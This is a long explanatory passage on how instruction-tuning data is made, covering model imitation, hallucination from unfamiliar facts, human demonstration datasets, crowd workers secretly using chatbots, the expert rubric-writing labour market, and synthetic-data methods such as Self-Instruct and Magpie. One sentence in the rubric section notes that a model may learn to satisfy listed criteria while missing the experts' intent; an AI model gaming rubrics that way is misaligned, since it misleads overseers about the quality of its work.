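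On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Larger base models helped, but more imitation data didn't. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The targeted data was 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the test.

| Model | No imitation data | General ChatGPT conversations | Targeted questions and answers |
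|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

The students did learn ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. One student explained the difference between two machine learning algorithms in a tidy, confident list that was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern as theirs. The risk of missing these errors is a serious problem for any study that relies on ratings alone, including LIMA.

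The title is too sweeping for synthetic data in general. The targeted data closed most of the gap for the 13B model, and Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation worked well for anyone who has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying for demonstrations. They also expected that matching ChatGPT broadly would take far larger and more varied datasets, which developers have since built. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 demonstrations, most of them generated with R1, and these models became much better at maths without reinforcement learning of their own.

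Factual knowledge has been harder to transfer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Qwen 3 4B base model separately on the Tülu 3 mixture, which has roughly one million mostly synthetic demonstrations, and on 3,468 first exchanges from the volunteer-written OpenAssistant Conversations. The Tülu model scored 71.7% on IFEval, against 57.5% for the OpenAssistant model, and was also better at coding. But when the models wrote short biographies, Wikipedia supported only 34.4% of the Tülu model's claims, compared with 36.0% of the OpenAssistant model's. The datasets differ in too many ways to show what caused the improvements, but the large, mostly synthetic dataset did not make the model reliable about facts.

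The 2023 conclusion still looks right for broad factual knowledge, since learning one fact about a person rarely helps with questions about another. It looks wrong for skills such as maths, where a student model can learn a method that works on new problems.

### Why unfamiliar facts could teach a model to guess

Demonstrations full of unfamiliar facts may fail to teach those facts and may also teach the student to make up answers. Suppose a historian writes a demonstration that names the architect of a small town hall, and the student saw nothing about the building in pretraining. The student gives the name a low probability, so training on it changes the parameters a lot. The student can lower the loss by memorising the name. It can also lower the loss on all such demonstrations by becoming more likely to produce some plausible name whenever a question asks for one. The second change carries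 over to new questions, where the student will confidently name an architect even when it has no information about the building.

A historian writing a demonstration makes a statement because she knows it is true, but the model trained on it learns to make similar statements without the knowledge behind them. Conversely, if a writer responds "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to decline questions it could answer.

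A teacher model that knows more than its student creates the same mismatch as a human author does, and the mismatch grows with the teacher's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models. One proposed remedy, contrastive decoding, tries to separate a teacher's way of following instructions from its knowledge. The argument also implies that whether a demonstration is safe or harmful depends on the student, because the same response can be familiar to one student and new to another.

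### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They first had to find out what their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded its "greedy" answer, which comes from always picking the most probable token, and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

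| Category | The base model's answers | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is always correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never correct, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is correct | 36% |

They fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown examples. It learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Its accuracy then fell as it learned the rest.

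At the peak, removing the Unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference, so up to that point they were merely useless. After 50 epochs, when the model had memorised everything, they were harmful. The damage was clearest when all the training examples came from one category:

| Training examples | Accuracy at the peak (%) | Accuracy after 50 epochs (%) | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs (%) |
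|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After training on Unknown facts alone, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong, although the base model had answered these correctly with every prompt. MaybeKnown examples were the best training data, and they improved the model's answers to questions it had previously got right only some of the time. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned more than style, because the choice of examples changed how well it could use knowledge it already had.

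They also fitted a straight-line relationship across all the datasets and epochs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model had learned, each as a fraction of the dataset. Learning Unknown examples equal to a tenth of the dataset therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The linear fit explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. The effect also appeared on kinds of question absent from training, but was less than half as large.

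Another test used a dataset that was half Unknown examples, with their answers replaced by "I don't know". At the peak, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model withheld some answers it would have got right.

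The experiment tested one model on answers of a few words, and the harm came after more epochs than most SFT runs use. A developer who makes two passes over the data might stop before the model has learned many of the unfamiliar facts. Still, Gekhman and colleagues note that the Llama 3 developers took the problem seriously enough to align their instruction data with what the model knew from pretraining.

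### Unfamiliar facts in real demonstrations

Becker and colleagues tested the argument on the long responses in OpenAssistant Conversations. They used another model to split each response into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim, then checked whether the Qwen 3 base model could answer them. By this measure, roughly a fifth of the claims were outside the base model's knowledge. Demonstrations written by ordinary volunteers, not just specialists, can therefore contain many facts that the model being trained has not learned.

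They then removed the unfamiliar claims, replacing a response with a refusal when too little was left. In the biography test, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% with the original demonstrations to 56.2%. Much of this improvement came from the model writing less. It refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. It also refused 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, most of them for creative writing.

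A more controlled comparison kept the instructions and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the factual claims in the other responses. The biography results were:

| Familiar share of factual claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1 |

The model refused far more often when its other demonstrations contained only familiar facts, even though the training data included 302 refusals in every case. This is the expected result if the argument is right. When every factual claim in training is familiar and the refusals cover the rest, the model can learn to answer questions about familiar facts and refuse others. Unfamiliar claims make that pattern less consistent. But going from 50% to 0% made almost no further difference, so the effect wasn't proportional, unlike the one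 in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. The responses also contained fewer claims in the lower rows, which could explain some of the difference in refusals.

The same problem occurs with model-written responses. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pretrained model wrote one set of demonstrations without retrieved documents and another with them. The student trained on the second set was less factual, probably because the documents supplied facts the student hadn't learned. Having the student's own base model write the responses doesn't fully solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues did this for questions that called for facts, 34.0% of the claims in biographies were supported, slightly fewer than with the volunteers' responses, because the base model also makes things up.

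Researchers disagree about why new facts do this damage. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) supports this view. It finds that models imitate their responses to unfamiliar training questions when asked new unfamiliar ones, and that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the damage mainly to interference, in which storing a new fact damages similar facts already in the model. It finds that the model forgets more when new and old facts overlap more, and less when training limits how far its outputs drift.

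Both mechanisms could operate at once. Interference better explains why Gekhman and colleagues' model lost answers it had known well, while a habit of guessing better explains why Becker and colleagues' model stopped refusing. A developer worried about guessing should change what the responses claim, whereas one worried about interference can change how the model trains on them.

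## Collecting responses written by people

A developer collecting human-written demonstrations has to decide whom to hire, what to ask of them and how to check their work. OpenAI described its choices for InstructGPT in unusual detail, and later projects copied parts of the design.

### How OpenAI hired and briefed its writers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test in four parts:

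- Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again checked for agreement.
- They wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

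The researchers used soft cutoffs of roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. Only one part involved writing a response, and it tested tact more than knowledge, so a candidate could pass without showing any ability to fix a program or explain a tax rule.

The contractors went through an onboarding process, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small to make it easier to stay in close contact with people doing the job full time. The instructions changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the final models, so they may well have written demonstrations that they would have marked down a few months later.

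Nineteen of the contractors answered a demographic survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Over 96% of the data was in English.

### Where the instructions came from

OpenAI already had customers sending text to GPT-3, but they rarely sent instructions, because GPT-3 was a base model and did not follow them well. The contractors therefore had to write the first instructions themselves, and OpenAI asked for three kinds:

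- A plain instruction could be any task, as long as the whole set was varied.
- A few-shot instruction came with several worked examples. "Give the sentiment for a tweet", for instance, might come with a list of tweets, each marked positive or negative.
- A user-based instruction matched something that people on the waiting list for OpenAI's service had said they wanted to do. Another contractor first rewrote the applications as vague tasks, to keep the applicants anonymous.

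OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it to users in early 2021. They sent it instructions mostly through a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and removed personal information from the training set.

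A contractor who received one of these prompts tried to work out what its author wanted and then wrote a response. The intent was not always obvious, because some prompts only implied a task, for example by giving two stories about a frog and leaving the model to write a third. Contractors skipped a prompt if its task was very unclear. This saved time, but it also removed some cases where a good assistant would ask what the user meant.

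The training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and customers wrote 1,430. These counts overstate the writing effort, because the researchers could turn an instruction that a contractor supplied with ten worked examples into ten demonstrations. Each demonstration used a different example as the one to answer and the other nine as context. For the tweets, that would mean ten demonstrations with one-word responses.

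### What the demonstrations achieved

The contractors most preferred the outputs of the models trained further with reinforcement learning, followed by those of the SFT model, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 without them.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared their SFT model with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections that turn existing language benchmarks into instructions. Each version trained on about 900,000 examples, roughly 70 times the number of demonstrations the contractors wrote. The FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the T0 version won 26.8%.

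This is probably because the public collections contained the wrong tasks. Benchmarks favour tasks that software can grade, such as classification and short question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favours the SFT model, which was trained partly on prompts from the same service as the test and graded by members of the team that wrote its demonstrations. But separate contractors who had produced no training data ranked OpenAI's models similarly.

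The InstructGPT paper also reports that contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when ranking model outputs. This figure doesn't measure how consistent their demonstrations were. There is no such rate for writing, because two people who each write a story about a frog will produce different stories even if both do the job perfectly.

### Human-written datasets that anyone can use

OpenAI did not release its demonstrations, so other organisations made their own. Databricks employees wrote the demonstrations for Dolly in March and April 2023. They covered the seven kinds of task in the InstructGPT paper and an eighth, free-form category. Databricks told them not to use any web source except Wikipedia. Tech Brew described the collection as a game in which employees could also adjust each other's examples.

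Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) built OpenAssistant Conversations with volunteers and released it in the same month as Dolly. Hugging Face's *No Robots*, also from 2023, follows InstructGPT so closely that 45.6% of its examples are open-ended generation, the same share that OpenAI reported among its customers' prompts. For the Aya Dataset (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), fluent speakers of many languages wrote new examples and corrected existing ones.

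| Collection | Writers | Checks | Size | Known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Brief guidelines, some editing by colleagues | About 15,000 demonstrations | Typos, factual errors, Wikipedia's biases |
| OpenAssistant Conversations | Over 13,500 volunteers | Ratings and rankings from other volunteers | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | Mostly young men, with a few people writing a large share |
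| No Robots | "Skilled human annotators" | Not published | 10,000 demonstrations | English only, with no details about the writers |
| Aya Dataset | About 3,000 fluent speakers | Review and editing by other speakers | About 204,000 demonstrations in 65 languages | Very uneven numbers of writers and examples per language |

A collection's size is a poor guide to how much new writing it contains. OpenAssistant's total includes the users' messages, and roughly a third of Aya's demonstrations are edits of existing text, some of which came from machine translation or templates. Dolly and No Robots are much smaller but closer to what most people mean by a human-written dataset.

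Most of the flaws are what one would expect from people writing responses for fun or as a side task at work. In the description published with its *dolly-v2-12b* model, Databricks warns of typos and factual errors in the data. Someone at the company later removed Dolly entries whose response just repeated the instruction.

Software can find suspicious responses in a human-written dataset, but a person still has to check them. The data-checking company Cleanlab ran an automated audit of Dolly and posted the results on Hugging Face. One Databricks employee had answered "Who invented the airplane?" with Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew in France in 1906. Many Brazilians would agree, but most reference books credit the Wright brothers' flight of 1903. Another employee was asked for the last prime minister to serve under Queen Elizabeth II and wrote only "Liz Truss". The audit gave both answers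 a confidence score below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the second is correct.

No Robots has the opposite problem, because its page has little information about how the data was created. The sections on who the annotators were and how they worked are blank, so readers have to take the description of them as "skilled" on trust. The page does include a warning that LLM judges' biases may give a model trained on No Robots lower scores than its responses deserve.

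### Why good responses are hard to get

The limiting resource for InstructGPT was people's time, not computing power. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A one-word label takes seconds to write, but a careful response to an expert question can take hours, and a developer must pay for that time again to get another 10,000 demonstrations. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends partly on what model-generated data the same money would buy.

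The problem is worse for prompts that require expertise. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip an evaluation if they lacked the knowledge for it, and code and languages other than English made up a tiny share of their data. That instruction is reasonable for a team of 40, but the dataset then covers what the team happens to know. In No Robots, 350 of the 10,000 examples involve coding. A useful response about drug interactions needs a pharmacist to write it and a second pharmacist to check it.

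Many of the responses people write are very short. Among demonstrations for the contractors' own instructions, the median length was 18 tokens, and a quarter were 9 tokens or shorter. The few-shot format explains some of this, since the right response to a classification task is often a single word. But the median response to customers' prompts was still only 39 tokens, or about two sentences. A model trained on such data will learn to be brief whether or not that suits the user. In one test, models continued sentences from a benchmark of toxic text, and graders ranked the SFT model last. The researchers suspected that its outputs were very short or degenerate.

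Writers also differ in style and care, and SFT trains the model to imitate careless responses along with careful ones. A uniform style like that of LIMA's 1,000 responses avoids some of this problem, but is much harder to achieve with hundreds of contractors at several companies.

### Llama 2 and the case for ranking instead

Meta ran into most of these difficulties with Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron, Martin and colleagues report that they started with millions of examples from public instruction datasets, but got notably better results from a smaller number of better examples written by their own paid annotators. They stopped collecting after 27,540 annotations. They also found that data from different annotation companies led to models of markedly different quality, so a developer could not assume that buying more demonstrations would give the same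 results.

To check the quality of this data, Meta manually compared the human responses in 180 examples with samples from the fine-tuned model. The model's responses were often competitive with the human ones. Meta concluded that annotators' time would be better spent on ranking, and then collected over a million comparisons between model responses.

This was a small check by the people who had built the model, and "often competitive" does not mean better. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, since SFT trains a model to match the annotators. Still, once a model can produce a response of about the same quality in a few seconds, it is hard to justify paying people to write more than the 27,540 already collected.

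Touvron and colleagues also argued more generally that even a model that imitated annotators perfectly would write no better than the best of them. They said people can often recognise a good response that they could not have written, just as they can criticise art without being able to paint.

Ranking responses also has a practical advantage over writing them, since one ranking yields several comparisons while one written response yields a single demonstration. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. Nine outputs make 36 pairs, so ranking them yields up to 36 comparisons, although these overlap heavily and carry less information than 36 separate judgments.

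Recognizing a good response is easier than writing one for a poem or a summary, but not necessarily for a long proof or a legal opinion, where finding a mistake can take as long as doing the work. And if every response shown to the annotator is wrong, even the best one is wrong, so somebody has to write a correct one.

### When workers use language models

All of this assumes that people write the responses they submit. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) tested this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks. They repeated an earlier study in which workers had summarised the abstracts of medical papers. The original summaries were a useful comparison because they predated ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote them.

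They trained a classifier to tell the original human summaries from ones that ChatGPT had generated, and ran it on the new submissions. They also recorded the workers' keystrokes, which showed whether somebody had typed a summary or pasted it in. Using both kinds of evidence, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

That estimate rests on fewer than 50 summaries, and summarising is a tedious task that people would hand to a chatbot, so it should not be applied to every dataset. But a larger follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, still put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and blocking copy and paste cut the share by about half.

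The follow-up also found that summaries written with language models were good but very similar to each other, which is bad if a developer is paying for human variety. But when the researchers asked workers not to use a model, the summaries left out more of the essential terms. A buyer who checks only for quality may therefore prefer workers who use a model even when asked not to.

Paying experts more has not solved the problem. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. As the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half, she began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the requests harder. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human. A classifier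 might well miss such text. The data companies ban this use of chatbots, and employees described a constant struggle to filter out the resulting text, but one worker's account doesn't show how common the practice is.

If a worker pasted in a response from ChatGPT, the demonstration is synthetic, even if it is listed as human-written on the dataset's page and the buyer paid the price of human writing. It is arguably the worst kind of synthetic data, because nobody knows which model wrote it. There is little doubt about InstructGPT's demonstrations, because its contractors finished before ChatGPT existed, but the doubt applies to every human-written collection since, including the four in the table above. Unless the developer watched the workers write, "human-written" now means only that they agreed to write the responses themselves.

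### The people who write for AI companies in 2026

The work has changed greatly since OpenAI hired its 40 contractors. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, began by using AI interviews to match engineers with employers. So many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data that it made this its business, and by 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Dzieza reports that its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Its competitor Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey managers, and Scale AI claims to have over 700,000 people with degrees. These firms also hire chefs, archivists and police sergeants, and one advert sought experts on the humour of North American teenagers.

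Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One of them, Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. On her first Mercor project, she joined several hundred people who were inventing requests for a chatbot, writing the ideal response to each, and listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later Mercor cancelled it.

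Advertised pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, compared roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at a firm called Volga Partners. In the typical category of work, the highest-paying platform offered a little over four times as much as the lowest-paying one. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also mentions rates of $150 an hour or more.

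Contractors don't earn the advertised rate while they wait for a project to start. Lora Kelley reported in the New York Times that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (reprinted in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). That averages about $133 each per day, less than half an hour's pay at Surge AI's top median rate. Many of them probably work only a few hours a day, and some are probably on much lower rates.

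Workers described tasks arriving at short notice and running out within minutes. In a Slack conversation that Dzieza quotes, a worker waiting to hear how long the evening's tasks would last wrote, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." On a later project similar to her first, Katya had to write requests that the model would fail in addition to the scoring criteria, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Chris, who had written for television, began turning off the monitoring software while he read instructions so that he would look faster, and kept working unpaid when he passed the time limit.

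In an essay that Longreads excerpted, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler similarly recalls being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change. Data companies also say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and stop people cheating.

These accounts come from people who chose to talk to a journalist or write about the job, so they may be unhappier than average. The contractors OpenAI surveyed were much more content, and 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair, though they were answering their employer. Working conditions can also affect the data, because a person who fears losing the project for being slow has a good reason to write the shortest acceptable response or let a chatbot write it.

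### From writing answers to writing criteria

A growing part of this work is writing rubrics, which are lists of requirements for a good response. For a memo on whether a mining company should build data centres, a rubric might award points for estimating the cost of electricity, noticing an error in the company's forecast and giving a clear recommendation.

Dzieza traces the demand to the industry's worry, in about 2024 and early 2025, that progress would stall. Models trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Software was an exception because a computer can run a program and check the result, which let models learn by trial and error. A financial analysis or a piece of advertising has no such test, and AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write such tests.

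An ideal response shows the model only one way to answer a request, whereas an LLM judge can use a rubric to score thousands of the model's own attempts at that request, including good ones that look nothing like what the expert would have written. This partly solves the problem that a model can only imitate its writers. However, the model may learn to satisfy the listed criteria while missing something the expert forgot to list.

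The shift is far from complete and hard to quantify. Many of the projects Dzieza describes involve writing both rubrics and responses. Some workers write rubrics, others grade them, and others take a finished rubric and write a "golden output", an ideal response that satisfies it. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers spend days acting out the work of an invented company and produce a hundred or more files. A second team uses these files to find tasks that a model fails, then writes new rubrics and golden outputs for them.

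Some workers also have to explain every step that led to their golden output in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud, so these human-written explanations imitate a model's.

Laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their models cannot yet do. Expert time is well spent on these tasks, because a judge has nothing to reward if the model never produces a good response, and an expert's answer may be the only good example available. Such tasks become rarer as models improve, and one worker told Dzieza that finding them sounds easy but is really hard.

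## Generating instructions and responses with a language model

A language model can write a demonstration for a fraction of a cent. Getting it to write a hundred thousand different ones is harder, because a model given the same request repeatedly tends to repeat itself. Most methods for generating demonstrations are designed to avoid this repetition. One that became popular early started from a short list of tasks written by people.

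### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write the demonstrations for its own fine-tuning, so the teacher and the student were the same model. They used the base version, which had no training in following instructions. With their labmates, they wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked instance. An instance is an output and, if the task needs one, an input such as a passage to summarise. These tasks formed a pool, and a program then repeated four steps:

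1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3. Number them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", write "Task 9:" at the end and let GPT-3 continue.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible outputs. The prompt includes 31 examples with the right answer.
3. Have GPT-3 write inputs and outputs for the task, after showing it worked instances of other tasks.
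4. Discard poor or repetitive results and add the remaining instructions to the pool.

The first step relies on base models' tendency to continue a prompt with similar text, which makes them bad assistants. GPT-3 responded to a request about the moon landing with more requests, but the same behavior produces new instructions when the prompt is a list of tasks that ends in "Task 9:".

For classification tasks, GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all belonged to one class. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks and had GPT-3 write the possible labels first, then an input to fit each one.

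The main filter in the fourth step uses ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the second would be rejected if the first were in the pool. "Compose some verse on the ocean" would be accepted, although it is nearly the same task as the first, because the filter compares only wording. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, and instances that give different outputs for the same input.

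The program produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, at a cost of about $600. One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 200:

| Question | Yes (%) |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92 |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79 |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58 |
| Are all three valid? | 54 |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them, and nearly half of the demonstrations contained errors. Wang and colleagues argue that most of the faulty ones were still in the right format or partly correct, so they could help teach the model to follow instructions.

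On 119 language tasks that were not in the training data, GPT-3 scored 6.8 before fine-tuning and 39.9 afterwards, measured by ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human-written demonstrations, scored 40.8. Much of the 33-point gain probably came from better behaviour rather than new ability. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should, which would give it a very low score even on tasks it could do.

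Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 instructions on more practical subjects, such as email and programming, and rated the models' responses to them. When they counted responses with minor errors as acceptable, the fine-tuned model came within 5 percentage points of the same InstructGPT model. Training on more than 16,000 instructions brought little further improvement, but GPT-3 did about 10% better when it was trained on outputs that a newer InstructGPT model had rewritten.

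### What Alpaca changed

Taori and colleagues used a stronger teacher from the start. The code page for Stanford Alpaca lists five changes to Self-Instruct:

- The teacher was text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model, instead of the base GPT-3.
- A new prompt told the teacher explicitly what the instructions should be like.
- The teacher wrote 20 instructions at a time.
- Classification tasks no longer had separate handling.
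- Each instruction had one instance, where Self-Instruct had generated two or three.

Most of these are simplifications, which make sense because a teacher that can follow instructions needs less elaborate prompting than a base model.

Alpaca's data cost less than $500, and its fine-tuning, which took three hours on eight GPUs, cost less than $100. Self-Instruct's data cost more in total, at $600, but that covered 82,439 instances at about 0.7 cents each, while Alpaca's 52,002 would be nearly a cent each at $500. The choice of student model was a more important change, because a university lab could train Alpaca's 7B model on its own, whereas Wang and colleagues had paid OpenAI $338 to fine-tune GPT-3 through its service.

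Alpaca also learned its teacher model's style. Taori and colleagues noticed that its answers, like text-davinci-003's, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. They restricted Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models.

Developers can also steer Self-Instruct towards particular subjects. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) extends it by removing duplicates from a list of topics, then prompting the model to write a new instruction of a given type about each remaining topic. This was meant to widen the range of adversarial instructions, which tend to elicit bad responses.

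### Making instructions harder

Human-written instructions tend to be easy or moderately difficult. *WizardLM* (2023) suggests that this is because few annotators are experts and writing hard instructions is tiring. It introduces Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing instructions to make them harder.

The program chooses one of six prompts at random for each rewrite. Five make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding data such as a table or code. The sixth is for writing a new, rarer instruction in the same field.

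The prompt for adding data contains worked examples. In one, the input is "Shell scp file", where scp is a command for copying files between computers. The output is a question from somebody who needs to copy a file from a server but can only reach it through port 80. They give the command they tried and the error they got, and ask how to specify the port.

The other four prompts that make instructions harder let the model add only 10 to 20 words at a time, because the researchers thought that a model trained on a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would generalise badly. They ran four rounds of rewriting, starting from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, and ended up with about 250,000. ChatGPT did the rewriting and wrote all the responses.

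A rewrite counted as a failure if ChatGPT judged it equivalent to the original, if it copied phrases such as "given prompt" from the rewriting prompt, or if the response had no real content. It also failed if the response was under 80 words and included the word "sorry". This last rule is a simple way to find instructions the teacher couldn't handle, but it also removes honest refusals of impossible requests, and a student trained without them may learn to attempt every request.

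The researchers trained a 7B model, WizardLM, on 70,000 of the new demonstrations and compared it with Vicuna, which had the same amount of training on ChatGPT conversations shared by users. Human annotators gave WizardLM a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on a test set that the researchers had built to include many hard instructions, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set.

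On the hardest instructions, the annotators preferred WizardLM to ChatGPT, by 42.9% to 35.0%, but GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT higher. GPT-4's ranking is easier to believe, since ChatGPT wrote every response that WizardLM was trained on. The researchers thought that tidy formatting had swayed the annotators.

### Writing for invented people

Another way to get variety is to put a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, into the prompt. The best-known collection is Tencent's Persona Hub. According to *Polypersona* (2025), it contains a billion personas drawn from web data.

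*BhashaKritika* (2025), a project on Indian languages, had a model write 50,000 more personas from Indian web pages. One is a young software engineer in Bangalore who codes all day and spends the night at the gym. Given this persona and a request for a maths problem, a model might write about fitting training sessions around a work schedule. Given a nurse, it might write about doses. Most of the variety comes from the web pages behind the personas, so the model doesn't have to supply it all.

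The persona usually shapes only the instruction. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), a model wrote a maths problem in the target language to suit a persona, and GPT-4o then solved it step by step in the same language. In *PersonaMath* (2024), a model used personas to rewrite existing problems and then solved the new versions.

Including a persona in the prompt used to generate responses can produce odd answers. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) includes a response in which a DeepSeek model, playing a fashion historian, names fast fashion as humanity's greatest unsolved problem. A student model trained on many such responses would learn to answer in different personas, which is only useful for role-play.

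### Leaving the user's turn empty

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, generated instructions without seed tasks or a prompt. They gave Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models only the part of the chat template that opens the user's turn. A chat model continues text like any other language model, so the models wrote what a user might plausibly say, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" The program then closed the user's turn, opened the assistant's and had the same model respond.

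This method's success is surprising because many developers mask the instructions in SFT. Xu and colleagues report that it works even on models trained with masking, and guess that these models retain some implicit memory of the instructions. Pretraining may also explain the result, since pretraining data increasingly contains chat transcripts, which would teach a model both sides of a conversation.

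The 8B model generated three million demonstrations and the 70B model generated one million, at an estimated cost of $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand, respectively. The 8B model needed 1.55 hours on four GPUs to write its instructions and 50 hours to write the responses. Responses take longer to write than instructions for models too, because they are much longer.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on different datasets. These are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for the judge's preference for long responses:

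| Training | Demonstrations | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, using Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 |
| Magpie, using Llama 3 8B Instruct | 300,000 | 22.0 |
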